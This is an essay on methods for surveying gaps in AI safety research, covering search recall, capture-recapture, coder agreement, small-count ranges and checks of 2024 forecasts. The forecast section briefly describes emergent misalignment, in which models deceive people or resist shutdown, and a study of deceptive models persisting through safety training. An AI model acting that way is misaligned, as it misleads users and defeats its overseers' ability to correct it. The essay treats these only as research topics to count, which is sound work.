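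A search can do well on average but badly on one topic. The weakest of the three searches found every known trial for 57 of the 105 reviews, but it missed 23 trials for one review. Complete searches can also do worse than these three. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* examined the main database searches behind nine reviews of medical tests. Those searches found 256 of the 302 papers included in the reviews (85 per cent), with a range of 60 to 100 per cent for individual reviews.

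Someone looking for gaps in AI safety should measure their search's recall, the share of relevant papers it finds, separately for each topic. Suppose, in an invented example, that a search returns 180 papers on interpretability and 8 on multi-agent safety. It finds 45 of 50 known interpretability papers but only 4 of 10 known multi-agent papers. Dividing each count by the recall for that topic gives about 200 interpretability papers and 20 multi-agent papers, so the multi-agent share of the two rises from 4 to 9 per cent. The corrected figure is still rough because, with only ten known papers, recall for multi-agent safety could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent, which would put the true number of papers between 12 and 48.

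The test takes little effort, and it would probably have exposed the code fault that initially left Delaney and colleagues with 61 papers instead of 80. The surveyor should also open the links, since a list can contain papers that don't exist, like the invented titles in one Shallow review entry.

Known papers are hard to collect for a topic that nobody has mapped, but the surveyor can still estimate how many papers exist by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* traces the method to ecologists estimating the size of animal populations. Suppose one list has 60 papers, another has 50, and 30 papers are on both. The first list contains 30 of the second list's 50 papers, or 60 per cent. If it also contains 60 per cent of all the papers on the topic, the total is 60 divided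 by 0.6, which is 100. The two lists have 80 different papers between them, so about 20 are on neither list.

Researchers often use a slightly different formula, which avoids dividing by zero when the lists have nothing in common. They add one to each of the three numbers, multiply the first two, divide by the third and subtract one. In this example that gives 99. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses this formula to estimate what share of infections the national system detects. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* uses capture-recapture to help work out which studies in systematic reviews are indexed in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

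The estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent. If both surveyors start from the same company websites, they will find many of the same papers. With 45 papers in common instead of 30, the estimate falls to 67, and both lists look nearly complete. Comparing the company papers collected by Delaney and colleagues with those collected by Strauss and colleagues would have this problem, because Strauss and colleagues reused some of Delaney's data.

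Two lists can be independent and still miss the same kind of paper, because capture-recapture estimates only how many papers the two searches had some chance of finding. If a topic has 200 papers but only 100 use the usual safety vocabulary, two keyword searches might find 60 and 50 of those 100, with 30 in common. The estimated total is then 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, and the surveyor has no sign that the other 100 papers exist. The estimate also leaves out research that companies never publish.

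Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If the surveyor recognises only 24 of the 30 shared papers, perhaps because some titles changed before publication, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. Silva and Oduro matched 79 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's papers from the conferences that both studies covered. The other 21 per cent may not all be matching errors, because some of those papers may have been in tracks that Silva and Oduro left out.

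The lists must also use the same definition of safety, and few surveys of AI safety do. Roytburg and Miller classed 1,882 of the matched papers as safety. In their first round of sorting, Silva and Oduro classed 3,172 papers as safety, including about 514 of those 1,882. With these figures, the formula gives an estimate of about 11,600 safety papers published by the conferences, or one in six of all the papers Silva and Oduro studied. This estimate is meaningless because the overlap is small only because the two teams disagree about what safety is.

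### Classification

Two people should sort the same sample of papers into categories without seeing each other's choices. The share of papers on which they agree can be misleading, because two people guessing at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible value of that difference. If they agree on 80 per cent of papers and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

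Correcting for chance agreement made a large difference in the conference study by Silva and Oduro. Two language models judged whether safety or ethics was important enough to each paper for it to stay in the count. They agreed on 85 per cent of papers, but kappa, which makes this correction, was only 0.46. Most papers passed, so two models that each passed most papers at random would often have agreed. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72 per cent agreement.

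Kappa can understate agreement when one label is this common, because it falls sharply even if the coders rarely disagree. Silva and Oduro therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, and got 0.79. One of them also reviewed the 34 papers where the models' answers for this label differed, and agreed with the study's model on 29. The label is probably more reliable than 0.46 suggests, though they still call it their weakest. It has a large effect on the measured size of the field, because it removed 990 of the 3,172 possible safety papers.

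Classification errors affect rare categories most. The invented figures below assume a collection of 1,000 papers and a classifier that finds 80 per cent of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others.

| Relevant papers | Correctly found | Wrongly accepted | Reported count | Share of the count that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 7 | 247 | 3% |
| 30 | 24 | 10 | 34 | 29% |
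| 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 81% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but it understates the large category by almost a fifth and makes the smallest look four times its real size. These errors can therefore hide a gap as well as create one. The middle row is the most misleading, because the reported 34 is close to the true 30 even though ten of the 34 papers don't belong in the category and six that do are missing.

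Silva and Oduro found three papers on model organisms, two on control and one on biological risk. If their classifier wrongly put one safety paper in a thousand under control, it would produce about two false hits, enough to account for both control papers. Their agreement figures don't help much with counts this small. The two models' labels matched well across seven broad groups, with a kappa of 0.83, but the group that includes model organisms has 259 papers. The labels could differ on all three model organism papers and the group's agreement figure would hardly change.

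A person can read three papers in an afternoon, so the false hits are easy to remove. Finding the missing papers takes longer because they are scattered through much larger categories. If four of the 422 papers on red-teaming were really about multi-agent safety, a random sample of 50 would have about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them. The surveyor would have to read more than half of the 422 to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one. Searching the large category for likely words, such as "collusion" or "multi-agent", and reading the matches is more efficient. The surveyor can also read a smaller random sample to find papers that use other terms.

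### Small counts

Even if every paper is sorted correctly, there can be too few papers to support a conclusion. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety among 80. If the 80 were a random sample and the true share were 3.7 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of finding none. A common shortcut for estimating that share is to divide three by the number of papers, which gives 3.75 per cent here. So we can't tell from a count of zero whether companies ignore the area or devote one paper in thirty to it.

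The table gives 95 per cent ranges for some of the other areas, calculated by the Wilson method, which Silva and Oduro also use. The method allows for error in both directions, so its upper limit for a count of zero is slightly higher than 3.7 per cent.

| Papers out of 80 | Areas | Published share | Range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Multi-agent safety; control | 0% | 0–4.6% |
| 1 | Model organisms | 1% | 0.2–6.7% |
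| 2 | Safety by design; unlearning | 3% | 0.7–8.7% |
| 3 | Honest AI; power-seeking | 4% | 1.3–10.5% |
| 31 | Enhancing human feedback | 39% | 29–50% |

The ranges for the seven smallest areas all overlap, so their ranking is almost meaningless. For example, finding one paper on model organisms and three on honesty doesn't give a funder good reason to prefer model organisms. But the difference between any of these areas and human feedback is far too large to be due to chance.

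However, the 80 papers were all those that met the team's rules, not a random sample. The rules left out some areas more than others, as the missed DeepMind work on multi-agent systems shows. Formulas for sampling error can't correct for that, so the ranges are best read as the minimum uncertainty, which would remain even if the search and sorting were flawless.

A larger collection narrows the range but doesn't remove this problem. Silva and Oduro found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, which puts the upper limit on the share of such papers at 0.18 per cent. They point out that such ranges don't cover classification error, and in their own check they found four papers elsewhere in the study that named these communities but that the model had missed.

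### Splitting and merging categories

The next check is to redraw the categories and count again. The surveyor should choose categories that a researcher in the area would accept, and choose them before seeing the new totals. Otherwise, the surveyor can easily keep adjusting the boundaries until a gap appears.

When a survey merges research areas into groups, the group totals can hide how small one area is. Silva and Oduro put multi-agent safety in a group that has 6 per cent of their safety papers, but 113 of the group's 132 papers are about supervising AI systems, so few are about multi-agent safety.

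Splitting a large area into many categories can make parts of it look neglected. Interpretability is the biggest topic in the conference study, but Shallow Review, the website that accompanies the annual review, divides work on the inside of models into 14 agendas. Two of these, causal abstractions and pragmatic interpretability, have three papers each. Someone who counted nearly empty agendas could report both as gaps. One of them might be real, since a method can be neglected within a popular area, but the small counts come mainly from how finely the reviewers divided the subject.

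The reported gap in multi-agent safety holds up fairly well under this test. The area makes up 3 per cent of the outputs listed in the annual review if only the two agendas on interacting AI systems count, and 7.5 per cent if everything under the "Multi-agent first" heading does. Its share is also small in the conference study. The reported gap in model organisms holds up less well. Delaney and colleagues listed model organisms separately from power-seeking and honesty, although a researcher might build a deceptive model to study either. Together, the three areas have seven papers, or 9 per cent of the total, close to the 11 per cent for safety evaluations.

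A reader can also change the boundary of the whole field, and Silva and Oduro intend their data to let people do this by adding reliability research back into safety. The effect would depend on the conference. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had included, Silva and Oduro classed 97 per cent as ethics or safety at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, but only 37 per cent at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The boundary matters most at conferences like NeurIPS, where almost all the technical safety papers appear.

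### Trends

A survey that improves its search from one year to the next will report growth even if the field doesn't grow. According to *Methodology*, the annual review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its reviewers say, "We looked harder and the field has grown," and put the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so 440 of the 500 extra links would have come from wider searching.

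This calculation assumes that output grows as fast as the field does, but it may grow faster. Silva and Oduro applied one rule to the same conferences every year, and their count of safety papers rose 121 per cent, from 580 in 2024 to 1,282 in 2025. If the annual review's material had grown that quickly, 300 links would have become about 660, and wider searching would explain only 140 of the extra 500. But the conferences are a doubtful guide, because they accepted far more papers on every subject in 2025 and hardly cover the forum posts that the review includes. The reviewers' estimate is probably closer for the research they follow, in which case most of the increase came from wider searching. Under both estimates, wider searching added links, so the number of links can't measure the field's growth.

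Reviewers can separate growth in a field from a change in search method by using the same search for both years. For example, they could run their 2025 search of preprint titles and abstracts on papers from 2024. The difference between the 2025 total and the new 2024 total would then show growth alone, and the difference between the new and original 2024 totals would show how much the first search had missed.

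Predictions have the same weakness when the measurement changes. In 2022 Stephen McAleese fitted a model that predicted 484 full-time technical researchers in 2025. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* he counted 620 and put the error at 22 per cent. But the second count included organisations he had missed in 2022, so the comparison tests both the model and the completeness of his first list. The prediction might have looked better if he had counted only the organisations he found in 2022 and any founded since.

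A falling share can also be mistaken for a shrinking area. Silva and Oduro report that agent foundations "almost disappeared" from safety research, falling from 17.6 per cent of the papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Those shares amount to six of 34 safety papers in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025, so the number of papers on agent foundations stayed roughly the same while the rest of the field grew about 45-fold. Someone worried about balance could still call that a decline, but the figures don't show researchers leaving the subject.

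### The 2024 forecasts and what happened

Another test is to compare a survey's predictions with what later happens. In September 2024, for example, Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted how company research would change over the next few years.

Nobody has repeated their count, so the nearest comparison is with the agendas in the Shallow Review for December 2024 to November 2025. The table matches each area to the agendas that best fit its 2024 definition. The last column counts papers and other outputs from the whole field, including universities and charities.

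| Area | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Forecast | Closest agendas in 2025 | Outputs, whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | Slow | Emergent misalignment | 17 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Slow | Theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs | 24 |
| Safety by design | 2 | Slow | Guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI, agent foundations | 17 |
| Control | 0 | Some increase | Control | 22 |
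| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase | Chain-of-thought monitoring, lie detectors, extracting latent knowledge | 37 |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some increase | Behavior alignment theory | 10 |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase | Unlearning | 18 |

The two columns of numbers can't be subtracted from each other because they cover different groups of researchers and follow different rules. But the entries also name researchers and funders, which gives some idea of which areas the companies joined.

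The forecast for model organisms has proved the least accurate. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in general. It may deceive people, give harmful advice or resist being shut down without being trained to do so. Researchers who train a model this way to study the result are building a model organism, even if they don't use the term. The people named under the emergent misalignment agenda include Miles Wang of OpenAI. Those named under a related agenda, which looks for ways to stop mild misbehaviour in training from spreading, include Monte MacDiarmid. He co-authored the 2024 study in which models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

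So researchers at leading companies continued such work despite the risk of alarming the public. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Companies may care less about such publicity than the incentives analysis assumed, or they may find the research more useful, since a company that retrains its models for customers needs to know whether a narrow change can worsen their behaviour on other tasks.

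The 17 outputs alone don't refute the forecast, because it concerned progress without help from governments, charities or universities. Emergent misalignment research had such help, including more than $1 million that the review lists from Coefficient Giving. Growth with outside money is consistent with the forecast, and may even have happened because funders acted on advice like it. Only the companies' own share of the work can show whether the analysis of their incentives was right, and the agenda counts don't report that share separately.

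The forecast seems to have held for safety by design. The review's entries for guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI list seven outputs in total, and the funders listed are mostly charities and public bodies. The entry for agent foundations lists ten outputs and no funder. Large company programmes in these areas would probably have shown up in the review, though a company could be exploring one of them privately.

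The evidence on multi-agent safety also fits the forecast by Delaney and colleagues. The review lists DeepMind as a funder of both agendas, but they had already made an exception for DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues credited the five companies they studied with 255 safety and reliability papers up to March 2025, after dividing credit for each paper among its authors. They described research on the safety of AI agents as "notably absent" despite the boom in products. This support is indirect, because their data extend only a few months past the forecast and agent safety includes work on a single agent.

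Honesty is the clearest case of an area that grew as expected. The 2024 report counted chain-of-thought monitoring, lie detection and the extraction of hidden knowledge as research on honesty. By 2025 these were three separate agendas, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all listed as funders of chain-of-thought monitoring. Control had no company papers in the 2024 count, but its entry now has 22 outputs and names the same three companies. The evidence for unlearning is weaker. Its entry has 18 outputs, and at least one of the researchers named, Johannes Treutlein, is also listed under Anthropic, but none of the funders visible in the entry is an AI company.

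The forecast about power-seeking can't be checked this way because researchers no longer treat it as a separate category. The closest agenda consists of formal models of how future systems might behave, and it lists no company as a funder. But experiments on power-seeking could easily appear under emergent misalignment or evaluations.

A rise in papers alone would also not confirm the forecasts of growth, because companies probably published more on most safety topics. The 80 papers in the 2024 count average about 31 a year. The review lists 47 outputs under Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI for 12 months, not counting their work under other headings. The two counts follow different rules, but if total output rose by half, an area with two papers a year would go to three without any change in the companies' priorities.

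A forecast of "somewhat increase" is too vague to score. A usable forecast would give a number, a date and a rule for counting. For instance, Delaney and colleagues could have predicted that safety by design would make up less than 4 per cent of the three companies' safety papers between August 2024 and July 2026, using the same search and categories. Anyone could now check this by running their public code. They also predicted that AI systems would assist with much more safety research. A count of topics can't test this because it doesn't record how people did the work.

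### A protocol fixed in advance

Most of these checks work better if researchers commit to them before seeing any results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a protocol that Navaie registered publicly beforehand to study a related question, whether alignment papers report their evidence well enough for others to rely on it. The protocol calls for a random sample of at least 30 papers from four areas: human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. Two people code each paper for five yes-or-no markers and report how well they agree.

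The paper gives results only for a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone, and describes the full study as in progress.

| Marker | Papers out of 10 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst cases or hostile tests | 4 | 17–69% |
| Is open about methods and materials | 1 | 2–40% |
| Has independent verification | 0 | 0–28% |
| States remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports results completely | 1 | 2–40% |

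None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie argues that such checks can't be common, even at the upper limit of 28 per cent. That is reasonable if "common" means in most papers, but checks in more than a quarter of papers would still be substantial. He also proposes a code of conduct that would require independent verification, so he has a stake in the result. The second coder in the full study should reduce any resulting bias.

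The 40 per cent figure for worst-case reporting mostly reflects how many papers Navaie took from each area, because all four papers on red-teaming or robustness had this marker and none of the other six did. In Silva and Oduro's conference count, red-teaming and robustness make up 32 per cent of the papers in four roughly matching areas. Weighting the pilot to match that share would lower the estimate to 32 per cent without recoding any papers.

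The protocol measures how researchers report their work, so it can't show which topics they neglect. But a survey of gaps could borrow its design and, before counting begins, register the search terms, the categories and how small an area must be to count as a gap. The survey would need a larger sample than Navaie's. If none of 30 papers had independent verification, the upper limit on the true share would fall from 28 to 11 per cent. Even then, with only seven or eight papers from each area, finding none in one area would be compatible with a true share of about a third.
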